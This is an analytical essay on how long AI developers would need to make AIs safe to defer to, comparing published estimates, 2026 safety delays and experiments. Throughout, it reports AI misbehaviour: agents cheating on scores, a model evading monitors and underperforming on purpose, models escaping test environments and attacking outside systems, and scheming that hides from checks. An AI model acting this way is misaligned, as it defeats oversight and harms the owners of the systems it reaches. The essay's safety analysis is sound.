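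Breaking the problem into parts makes the disagreements easier to see, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Suppose an expert estimates three numbers to be multiplied together, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of nearly seven. If the expert is too optimistic by a factor of three on all of them, the product will be wrong by a factor of 27.

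People normally learn whose forecasts to trust by comparing past forecasts with what happened. This takes many forecasts, because luck can hide a lot of overconfidence. Suppose an expert is right only 70% of the time when she says she is 90% sure. She still has a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten such forecasts right. The first handoff would provide only one result, and it would come too late to inform the decision.

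Even that result would leave most of the estimates untested. Experts might estimate the chance of success after two, four and eight months of preparation, but the developer can try only one of these. If it spends eight months and the handoff goes well, it still won't know whether four would have been enough. If the handoff goes very badly, there may be nobody left who is able to check the estimates.

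Experts can build a track record on shorter-term forecasts, such as when AIs will stop claiming to have finished work they haven't done. That record would at least show who tends to be overconfident, though someone who predicts capability well may not be good at predicting how hard alignment is.

In the meantime, their inputs can change quickly. Kokotajlo expects coding to be automated once AIs can complete tasks of a certain length, measured in human working time, 80% of the time. The AI Futures Project reported that he had cut that length from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the length of task AIs can manage doubles every four months, that change alone brings the forecast forward by about six months. Greenblatt added a note to one of his estimates in the forum comment, saying that it was too pessimistic and that he didn't know what he thought overall. Such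 revisions are reasonable when the evidence changes, but a developer with a six-month lead could see its estimate of the cost move by more than six months.

### Writing scenarios

Scenario writers instead ask experts for a detailed sequence of events. *AI 2027* drew on extrapolated trends, war games, expert feedback, its writers' experience at OpenAI and their earlier forecasting successes. Scenarios are good for exposing problems of timing. For example, a writer who has to say what happens each month may notice that a treaty meant to give the AIs more time takes effect after they have already run out.

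A scenario doesn't measure how long anything takes. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, for example, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040, but that delay isn't an estimate of how much time alignment needs. Detail can also make a scenario more convincing than it should be. If a plan has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of working given that the earlier ones did, the whole plan has only about an 11% chance of working.

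Writers can also give too little thought to the step that requires the most work. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its writers agreed that making AIs competent enough at philosophy might be very difficult and might not happen by default, and wished the team had thought about this more carefully.

CFG, a European think tank, collected outside experts' views in structured feedback sessions when it wrote its AI scenarios. It also got informal feedback from other scenario projects, including *AI 2027*. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but if the resulting scenarios agree with *AI 2027*, that is weaker evidence than agreement between teams that had never spoken.

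### Extrapolating from weaker AIs

A developer can also estimate the cost from the AIs it already has. It records the work needed to align each generation to a given standard, then extends any trend to the generation it wants to defer to. This method uses real measurements, but it assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue.

Even without any sudden change, a few measurements can fit very different forecasts. Suppose the first three generations took about two, three and four months to align (these numbers are invented). If each generation adds a month, the seventh will take eight months. If the work doubles every two generations, the first three would have taken 2, 2.8 and 4 months, almost the same as before, but the seventh will take 16.

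The developer also has to measure the right thing. Redwood Research points out that an easy-to-run test can show which of two training methods is better without showing how good either is. Nobody can tell from a score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, how good a chatbot will be. A developer might see its AIs improve every month on an easy-to-run test of honesty and still not know how many more months it will take to make them trustworthy enough.

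Employers extrapolate too when they decide whether to hire someone based on a few days of trial work. They can do this because they have known many people and have some idea how trial work relates to later performance. Redwood Research notes that people have much less experience with how AIs vary in their abilities and habits, and that a developer experimenting with training methods may produce AIs that differ from one another more than people ever do.

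### When the trend breaks

Some design changes would make the earlier measurements irrelevant. People can now learn a lot about many AIs by reading their written reasoning. According to the *Distillation*, the roadmap includes plans for a scenario in which AIs reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read directly, and in which the available decoding tools are only slightly useful. The cost of monitoring AIs that reason in text would then be a poor guide to the cost of monitoring these AIs. The developer would at least know that it had changed the design, and could revise its estimate.

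The start of scheming would be harder to notice. Suppose three generations of AIs gave 40, 20 and 10 false reports per thousand tasks. If the trend held, the next generation would give five, but the developer finds only one. The developer may conclude that alignment is getting cheaper and shorten the preparation, but the AI may have started scheming and learned to lie only where nobody would check. In that case, the true cost would have jumped even though the measured cost fell. The *Distillation* warns that a method could fail in this way while the developer still thinks it works.

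A developer could allow for this by making separate estimates with and without scheming. Suppose preparation would take 4 months if the AI isn't scheming and 24 if it is. With a 20% chance of scheming, the average is 8 months. Greenblatt guesses that the chance is about 20% for AIs that outperform people at coding and about 40% for AIs capable enough for handoff, which would raise the average to 12 months. Neither average is a good basis for a plan, though, because preparation would take either 4 months or 24.

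Researchers can try to estimate how much work it would take to deal with scheming by studying stand-ins for it. In one experiment, an AI expressed conservative political views only when it was confident it was talking to a conservative. Researchers could measure how much work it takes to find and remove such a habit, but this AI, unlike a schemer, isn't trying to stop them. According to the *Distillation*, about half of the value of such studies would probably come from AIs that had started to scheme naturally, which are the hardest to catch.

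The trend could also go in the other direction. According to the September post, more capable AIs may learn from fewer examples. Developers could then train them on a smaller number of well-designed tasks and grade each one carefully, which might make scheming less likely.

### Which inputs a developer could measure

Before handoff, a developer could measure how fast its AIs run and how many copies its chips can support. It could run a trial project for a month and record how long the AIs waited for a person, which would give it a realistic estimate of the human share of the work to use in Amdahl's formula. It could also give the same project to 100 AIs and then to 1,000, to see how much the extra copies helped. This comparison would work best on projects whose results people can grade, so it might overstate the gain on conceptual work.

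It could also record the labour and computing power behind each gain in capability, and the work needed to fix each fault people found. It could compare experts' short-range forecasts with what happened.

An AI developer can't measure the total amount of alignment work that remains, or the longest chain of ideas within it, because both depend on discoveries that nobody has made. It also can't directly measure the work needed to align a successor AI that doesn't exist yet. It might learn that its AIs are scheming if it catches one, but if it catches none, it still has to estimate the chance that they are.

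## What do results from current AI systems say about the cost?

Nobody has attempted a full handoff, so there is no direct measurement of its cost. But researchers have measured parts of the work on current AIs, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training to make their models safer. The encouraging results so far involve faults that a test can score.

### Fixing known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether AI agents could train known faults out of other models. They chose ten faults, including deception, giving in to a user's false belief, and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one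 chip, get a score, and read what the other agents had tried. The score combined three to five public tests, and a method got no credit unless it improved the results on all of them. The researchers also rejected any method that damaged the model's general ability.

The best methods reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large, and they mostly persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when agents worked towards only one test, the improvement didn't carry over. Fixing a fault with little effort therefore depends on somebody having built several good tests for it.

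Chen and colleagues also paid 28 AI safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for fixing seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents found something better than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, so five would have cost roughly $130 by then, excluding the chips used for training. A researcher at $150 an hour cost up to $1,200. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents tested about 150 methods, and the best of 150 scores is partly luck. Still, the agents searched training methods very cheaply, and giving them a researcher's idea to start from made no difference.

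A smaller experiment by the same team comes closer to what AIs would have to do after handoff. Claude Sonnet 5 had to remove all ten faults from an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is encouraging, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for that audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The researchers didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

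Monitoring caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A developer whose agents tried harder to hide their cheating would have to spend more on checking them.

Faults that take a long time to appear are also slower to fix. Suppose five agents work in parallel and each makes 30 attempts at a fix. If an attempt takes an hour and a half, they finish in about two days. If the fault shows up only after an AI has worked on a task for two days, the same 150 attempts take two months. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

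### Research without a test to aim at

Much alignment research has no score to improve. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if no AI is scheming, automated alignment research can contain mistakes that neither people nor AIs notice.

AIs' skill at open-ended research is hard to measure because somebody has to judge the results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who had written those papers grade the results. One was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI usage, and chips for its experiments.

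The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable but rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

Kirgis and colleagues attribute much of the failure to poor judgement. The agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak experiments. When reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning it. Both agents stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent, and the researchers doubt that extra time would have changed much. Dividing an amount of work by the speed of the AIs gives a valid estimate only if the AIs would eventually succeed, and these agents might not have.

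The agents were fairly honest, unlike the AIs Greenblatt describes, which oversell unfinished work. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the researchers found no significant cheating. A developer that checked only for dishonesty would have found little wrong with these agents, but their conclusions didn't follow from their evidence.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found. If AIs can judge research better than they can do it, developers could use them to train AIs to do better research and to save human reviewers' time. But both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones or would reject any paper. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight.

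Two papers are a very small sample. The graders co-authored the study and knew that AIs had written the work, and the study's core team includes people known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. The team disclosed this and published the reviews so that others could check them. It also repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in similar ways, though it used up its whole budget in just over two days. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model. The study is therefore good evidence that capable agents failed at some research of this kind in mid-2026, but much weaker evidence of how often they fail or how long that will last.

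Together, the two studies suggest that alignment could take less work while the deference tax rises. Suppose alignment and capability research each take 100 units of work, for a tax of 100%. AIs then do all the work that tests can score, at almost no expense. If that work is half of alignment research and 90% of capability research, 50 units of alignment work and 10 of capability work remain, so the tax is 500%. These shares are invented, and neither study measures them.

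### Supervising a more capable AI

After handoff, AIs would have to supervise successors more capable than themselves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this with games in which one language model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. The paper measured general capability with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games out of eleven. The paper used the results of many pairings to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points above the overseer.

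| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guesses is right half the time.

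These estimates already allow the overseer to proceed in smaller steps, supervising a slightly stronger model that then supervises a stronger one, and so on. In the formula Engels and colleagues use, smaller steps help only if the overseer has an advantage over an equally capable opponent. Suppose the final opponent is 800 points more capable, and each point of capability adds one point of skill in the game for both sides. If the overseer's advantage is also worth 800 points, it succeeds 50% of the time in one step, 83% in two and 88% in five. With no advantage, an overseer facing a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time in one step and 6% in two.

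A developer that needs reliable oversight may therefore have to raise capability in small steps and run a round of checks at each one, or first find tasks that favour the overseer. The study doesn't show how many months either would take. Its models were prompted to play a part, and the games are much simpler than real research. Catching a hidden flaw in a short program is also a different problem from judging whether a successor shares people's aims.

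### When evidence gets harder to collect

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that written reasoning is less useful for monitoring Astra, released in September 2026, than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information, can do more without writing any reasoning, and is better at controlling what it writes when asked. Forkast reports that the last measure rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra.

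When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded. For example, it could deliberately do badly on a test without a monitor detecting it. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a complicated task inside ordinary text, so the danger may be limited to misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. Astra was following instructions in these tests, so they aren't evidence that it would try to evade monitors without being told to.

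On most of OpenAI's tests, Astra behaved better than Sol. In one, an AI working on a very difficult security problem could cheat by attacking a separate system. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real internal tasks and found serious misbehaviour 34 times with Astra and 73 times with Sol. But it identified this misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is less revealing. The security result is more convincing because it depends on what the models did.

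Even that result may not apply broadly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran its own simulated security exercises. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The institute isn't sure how well these results apply to real situations, because Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation.

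Apollo Research, another outside tester, found that in 50.6% of samples at the highest level of effort, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way. At that rate, a developer that discards every run in which the AI mentions a test needs about twice as many runs to get the same amount of evidence. The developer still can't discard the runs in which the AI suspects a test but doesn't write that down.

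A clean record is also weaker evidence when an AI reveals less, because monitors miss more of its failures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored AIs use. If a developer used all its chips to run and monitor AIs after handoff, monitoring alone would lengthen a one-month stage by 20%, or six days. OpenAI's monitors look for things like unauthorised access and data theft, so the estimate doesn't include checking whether an AI's research or strategy is any good.

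Astra also has a new design that lets it do more of its processing internally. OpenAI is fairly confident that the design didn't make Astra better at controlling its written reasoning. The safety experts Fortune (2026) interviewed worried more that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could follow an AI's reasoning. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Without one, a company that kept its AIs' reasoning readable might fall behind rivals that didn't.

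### What the delays of 2026 bought

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had crossed the boundaries of security tests and reached real computer systems. Both companies delayed work while they improved their safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic had already started some of its repairs in the spring. Much of the delay affected reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks.

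| Company | What it held back | How long | What the delay was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Smaller runs to test behaviour and safeguards |
| Anthropic | All changes to the tasks it uses in reinforcement learning | About a month from April | Repairing faulty tasks and rebuilding the review process |
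| Anthropic | Higher-risk training tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Monitoring that blocks dangerous actions immediately |
| Anthropic | The usual work of about 150 product engineers, and most new features | From April, with most teams finished by early summer | Security, reliability and privacy |

If the 150 engineers each spent two to three months on this, the total was 25 to 38 person-years of work. A two-week delay would use up 5% to 25% of the two-to-nine-month lead that Greenblatt considers. The actual pause probably used up less, because other work continued and a major rival was also holding back some of its training at around the same time. The loss of lead could still be more than two weeks if the hold on the largest run also delayed the next model.

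Of these examples, Anthropic's spring freeze most resembles the ongoing work that a deference tax would have to cover. The company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them, and people had to decide what to do about each task its tools flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the tasks in use because they were broken or rewarded cheating. To test the effects of training on such tasks, it trained a model on 80 of those that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Faster capability work therefore created more safety work, which was slowed by the need for human review.

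On 18 August, OpenAI said it was holding its largest run until it had more evidence of alignment from smaller runs, and it gave no date for going ahead. A developer that waits for evidence can't know in advance how long the delay will be.

The length of a pause also depends on what a company is willing to give up. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that slowing down should mean taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that is. If a company resumes after two weeks because it has met a demanding standard, the length of the pause is some evidence of the cost of meeting it, but if it resumes because customers are waiting, the length mostly reflects commercial pressure. Anthropic required its reassigned teams to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, which makes that episode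 somewhat more informative, though outsiders can't tell how demanding the criteria were.

None of these delays puts an upper limit on the cost of handoff. The companies resumed work with people still in charge and with monitors that could stop the AIs. They didn't have to show that an AI would make good strategic decisions or design a trustworthy successor, and they could pause again if something went wrong.

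Preparing for handoff could cause shorter delays than these, even though handoff requires much more trust. Some of the money and time was spent on overdue repairs, such as replacing the single layer of protection that Anthropic had largely relied on in its evaluations. A developer preparing for handoff might already have those safeguards, and better AIs might do much of the remaining engineering.

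## How far apart are the estimates, and why?

Published estimates of how long it would take to make AIs safe to defer to range from about a month to decades. They differ this much largely because people are estimating different things, such as how long AIs need after handoff, how long a company could afford to wait, or how long the whole world should wait. The remaining difference comes mostly from disagreement about whether developers can find and fix misalignment by testing, and whether they can reach the basin of good deference.

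### The published figures

The shortest figure is in Redwood Research's February 2026 essay on deference. Greenblatt thinks AIs with a good start would have a pretty high chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate reserve of time, such as one month. He puts the chance at over 90%, with a question mark after the number. People would also need at least a few months before handoff to work out how to make it safe.

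Greenblatt's Plans A to E, from October 2025, cover how much time a developer might have. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and a ten-year lead. The lead shrinks to one to three years in Plan B and two to nine months in Plan C. In Plan D, a small team inside a company gets limited computing power for safety and little other support from the company's leaders. In Plan E, hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort, so the main task is to persuade people to care.

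He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. The extra ten years can't account for the whole difference, because Plan A also assumes cooperative governments, heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled rise in capability.

The AI 2040 alignment roadmap, by Greenblatt and Larsen, plans for a lead of one to twelve months. It assumes that the leading company's management would accept a delay of several months but lean towards pressing on. Management would also run a large risk of AI takeover to improve the company's chances of winning. Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a very rough draft, similar to internal research notes. They think AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if a company follows their plan, and they expect real companies to behave much less reasonably.

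Kokotajlo's estimates are longer. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, he argued that alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, even with help from AIs as good as human experts. He expects it to take more than a year. He thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough if people did all the research themselves, but he finds it plausible that a few years would be enough with a billion aligned AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. He doubts developers will get that long, since he and his colleagues give their proposal, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening.

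That proposal is also called Plan A. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2040*, explains in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* why the plan allows about a decade for alignment research.

The longest estimate is "potentially decades", which is how long Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expect it to take to solve the critical alignment problems. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a worldwide halt led by the United States and China. Nobody would be allowed to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers had solved those problems.

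| Author | Date | Quantity | Conditions | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | February 2026 | Preparation time | People have to understand and check the work | At least a few months |
| Greenblatt, for Redwood Research | February 2026 | Reserve | The AIs start out well and aren't scheming | About one month, for a chance of success of perhaps over 90% |
| Greenblatt, Plan A | October 2025 | Lead time and takeover risk | Strong international cooperation | Ten years, 7% |
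| Greenblatt, Plan E | October 2025 | Lead time and takeover risk | Almost no dedicated effort | Almost none, 75% |
| Greenblatt and Larsen, AI 2040 roadmap | July 2026 | Lead time | A responsible company is ahead | One to twelve months |
| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | Time to solve alignment | AIs as good as human experts help | Probably more than a year |
| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | Time to solve alignment | People do all the research | Probably more than a decade |
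| Kokotajlo | July 2026 | Time to solve alignment | A billion aligned AIs work at 100 times human speed | Plausibly a few years |
| Astral Codex Ten | July 2026 | Length of a pause at the level of top human experts | The US and China have a deal they can verify | About ten years |
| Scher and colleagues | 2026 | Length of a worldwide halt | Nobody builds AIs that could automate AI research | Potentially decades |

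None of the figures in the table comes from a measurement, and its ten rows represent far fewer than ten independent opinions. Greenblatt wrote or co-wrote five of them. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published the roadmap, and Alexander worked on both of the project's scenarios.

### How long a developer could wait

The decade in *AI 2040* is a judgement about how long a deal could safely last. According to Astral Codex Ten, the biggest danger of going too slowly is that the agreement falls apart. The START and New START treaties on nuclear weapons together lasted a few decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

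Either side might also cheat. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to start a runaway improvement in AI. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, until people could train a dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might have helped them avoid. He thinks these dangers rule out a delay of centuries but not one of decades.

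Most of that decade is preparation time, because people would keep the AIs under control until about 2040. The AIs would work in guarded data centres, with connections so slow that copying an AI out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did. The ten years therefore correspond to Greenblatt's "at least a few months" of preparation, not to his one-month reserve.

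After handoff, Alexander's scenario has much less time pressure, because trustworthy AIs could stop anyone from breaking the deal or launching nuclear weapons. So if the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure about superintelligence, he would let them have it. He would allow those 60 years without predicting that AIs will need so long, whereas Greenblatt is estimating the least time AIs could manage with in a race.

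Estimates of the available time are fairly close when they assume similar politics. Scher and colleagues think that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which is well within both the two to nine months of Greenblatt's Plan C and the roadmap's one to twelve months. Scher and colleagues also think a pause by the US and China without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Estimates of how long the work would take differ much more.

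### Putting the figures on a common basis

Greenblatt's one-month estimate excludes preparation. If preparation takes three months, about the least that "a few" could mean, the total is roughly four months, which Greenblatt doesn't think would be safe. Kokotajlo's total is more than a year, but it covers the whole way to superintelligence, including stops to rethink the approach and restart training.

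His 90% also assumes that the AIs aren't scheming. He guesses that AIs capable enough for handoff have about a 40% chance of scheming. If a developer did nothing about this, the overall chance of success would be about 54%, which is the 60% chance that the AIs aren't scheming multiplied by the 90% chance that they then succeed. This helps explain how he can be optimistic about AIs with a good start and pessimistic about the roadmap. To raise the overall chance to 85%, the developer would have to reduce the chance of scheming to about 6%, and the one-month figure doesn't include any of that work.

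The estimates also differ in who does the research. Scher and colleagues want to stop development before AIs can automate AI research. Their proposed agreement would ban new training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1, and would restrict research into better algorithms. Existing AIs could stay in use, but people would have to do most of the alignment research.

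Scher and colleagues don't say exactly how long the research would take people, but if it took 30 years, AIs working 100 times as fast would need less than four months. Decades of human research and months of AI research can therefore be the same amount of work. Kokotajlo's own estimate falls from more than a decade to a few years when AIs take over the research. But this requires having the AIs that the MIRI researchers want to prevent, and being able to trust them.

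Speed doesn't account for the whole gap. Redwood Research suggests that the first AIs a company defers to might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times human speed, each would do two and a half years of thinking in a month. Each of Kokotajlo's AIs would do 300 years of thinking in three years, and there would be a billion of them. Some of this difference arises because Greenblatt stops counting when the AIs can easily stabilise the situation or the software-only singularity fizzles out, while Kokotajlo wants a solution that works for superintelligence. Greenblatt's month is also added to the time the AIs take to become more capable. And Kokotajlo was describing an amount of labour that might well be enough, which could be far more than the minimum. It isn't clear how much they would disagree if they answered the same question.

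People also accept different levels of risk. A 90% chance of success leaves a 10% chance of failure, and Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They point out that many industries, including the nuclear industry, take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

Differences in how much risk people accept could alone produce very different estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of failure is 10% with a one-month reserve and halves each time the reserve doubles. Reducing the risk to 1% would take ten months, and to 0.1% more than eight years. Two people who agreed on every technical question could then ask for one month or eight years. In practice, the risk would probably stop falling at some point, since a longer reserve doesn't help if the AIs are scheming.

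No one in the table expects more time to remove the risk entirely. Kokotajlo estimates roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under *AI 2040*'s Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but recommends the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Greenblatt estimates 7% for his own Plan A, though that figure covers only takeover by AI.

### Can developers find their mistakes in time?

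The case for a short preparation is that developers don't need a general solution to alignment if they can reliably notice when an AI is misaligned and correct it. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* compares this to a child's first attempt at bowling. The child will almost certainly miss, but if bumpers block most of the gutters, the ball will still hit some pins. For early AGI, meaning the first AIs about as generally capable as people, the essay recommends building and testing safeguards that let developers change course if they have made a misaligned model.

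This would save a lot of time, because a developer could start with methods it only partly understands and improve them as it went. The experiments on known faults give the idea some support, since AI agents found effective fixes within days once they had good tests. It also fits Greenblatt's plan to hand off at the lowest capability that would work.

Kokotajlo's interviewer asked why it wouldn't be enough for developers to keep learning from failures, as OpenAI would from the incident in which its AIs broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Kokotajlo answered that a scheming AI could hide its failures until it was too late. Developers would fix the failures they could see and might believe they were making good progress.

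He also expects delays to add up. Developers may change the basic design of their AIs several times on the way to superintelligence, and each design involves several training runs and many smaller adjustments. If they had to stop five times for three months each, to use invented numbers, they would lose 15 months. He adds that the problem is deep and unsolved, and that even much easier things usually take more than three months.

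Using several safeguards partly addresses the worry about hidden failures. If five independent checks each catch 70% of misaligned AIs, only about one misaligned AI in 400 will get past all five. But if one misaligned AI in ten is capable enough to fool every check, the developer will miss at least 10% of misaligned AIs, however many similar checks it adds. Extra checks therefore help most when they fail for different reasons, and an AI's effort to pass them is a reason for all of them to fail together.

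Scher and colleagues argue that the hardest alignment problems may appear only in AIs so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure. Developers would then get only one attempt at these problems, after practising on easier ones. Scher and colleagues also point out that developers haven't solved problems that should be far easier, such as stopping models from cheating and lying to users, or from breaking their rules in response to carefully worded requests.

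This record is less decisive than it sounds. AIs give in to carefully worded requests, so their good behaviour doesn't survive a determined attack. That matters for handoff because an outsider might turn the AIs against their developer, but it is weaker evidence of what an AI does when nobody is attacking it. Cheating and lying are more relevant, but developers know about them because they are visible, which also shows that testing can find faults.

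In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a reason to expect a period in which testing still works. He thinks AIs may become gradually less aligned as they become more capable, because they will act more independently, scheme more coherently, have more unfamiliar options and draw stranger conclusions from their training. AIs at the level of top human experts would be only partway through this change. They might be able to do useful alignment research without being entirely hostile, and people could check them while keeping them confined.

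The dispute therefore depends a good deal on when AIs can do most of the alignment research and when they can hide misalignment from every test. If they can do the research well before they can hide misalignment, developers have time to make mistakes and correct them. If both abilities arrive at about the same time, developers may get no warning. Nobody knows which will come first or how far apart they will be, and the answer could differ from one design to another.

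### Can developers reach the basin?

Greenblatt is confident about the period after handoff because he thinks AIs with a good start wouldn't have to solve alignment for superintelligence straight away. In Redwood Research's account, they would first work on aligning future systems and on whether anyone should build a more capable AI at all. They could spend a long time on that question by human standards, and ask people for advice while there was still time.

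If people could solve alignment during a 30-year halt, AIs with the same judgement, honesty and concern for the outcome could probably do the same thinking much sooner, though they might still have to wait for some experiments. If people couldn't solve it in that time, the AIs might not either, but they could recognise this and advise against going further.

The MIRI researchers' best reply is that nobody knows how to produce such AIs. Training adjusts hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers until the AI behaves well, and people can't read most of the result or set a particular goal by hand. An AI that acts like a wise and honest expert in training may have learned something else that only looks the same there. Scher and colleagues therefore think Greenblatt's 90% depends on developers having already solved the hardest part.

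Their paper doesn't try to prove that this part is too hard. It gives general reasons to think success is far from guaranteed, and argues that this is enough to justify a halt. Greenblatt doesn't claim that a rushed effort is likely to get a good start either, and he takes seriously the possibility that the basin is very hard to reach. The two sides may therefore disagree less about how hard the problem is than about what to do when nobody knows.

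A compromise figure, such as a reserve of five years, would make little sense. AIs that start inside the basin might need much less time, and AIs that start outside it would have five more years in charge in which to do harm. Developers can, however, use extra time before handoff to get the AIs into the basin, or to find out that they can't.

If deference isn't feasible, developers need an alternative. Greenblatt says he might be happy with a pause of several decades while people do the alignment research, which is close to what MIRI wants. He says the same of emulated minds, which are detailed computer copies of human brains. He thinks both would probably be harder to bring about than deference. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will for the halt they propose doesn't yet exist.

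The roadmap includes a guess, with very low confidence, that researchers could emulate a human brain within three to five years of having fairly powerful AIs. They would need a huge amount of AI labour and possibly trillions of dollars. Fast copies of trusted people could then handle the situation without anyone relying on an AI's judgement. But the roadmap describes this as almost hopeless for a company with a lead of one to twelve months. A company that couldn't reach the basin would need governments to give it several more years.

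## How much lead time is needed when the cost is uncertain?

A developer that hopes to defer to its AIs has to choose a handoff date before it knows how long the work before or after handoff will take. Each extra month of preparation makes the first AIs safer to defer to but leaves them less lead time. Redwood Research expects that developers will have to guess how much lead time the AIs will need. Its essay on deference compares how much another month of human work would add to the chance of success with what the AIs could do with that month after handoff.

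### Dividing a six-month lead

The comparison is easier to follow with numbers, all of them invented here. A developer has a lead of six months. If it handed off immediately, there would be a 50% chance that its AIs were good enough to defer to. Preparation raises this chance quickly at first and then more slowly. After t months it is

1 − 0.5·e^(−t/2),

which is about 70% after one month, 89% after three and 96% after five. After handoff, the AIs will need a reserve of one month (60% likely), three months (30%) or nine months (10%). The handoff succeeds only if the AIs are good enough and the reserve is long enough. If the two are independent, the developer can multiply their chances.

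| Lead | Preparation | Reserve | Chance the AIs are good enough | Chance the reserve is long enough | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5 months | 1 month | 96% | 60% | 58% |
| 6 months | 3.6 months | 2.4 months | 92% | 60% | 55% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 months | 89% | 90% | 80% |
| 6 months | None | 6 months | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 12 months | 9 months | 3 months | 99.4% | 90% | 89.5% |
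| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 88.8% | 100% | 88.8% |

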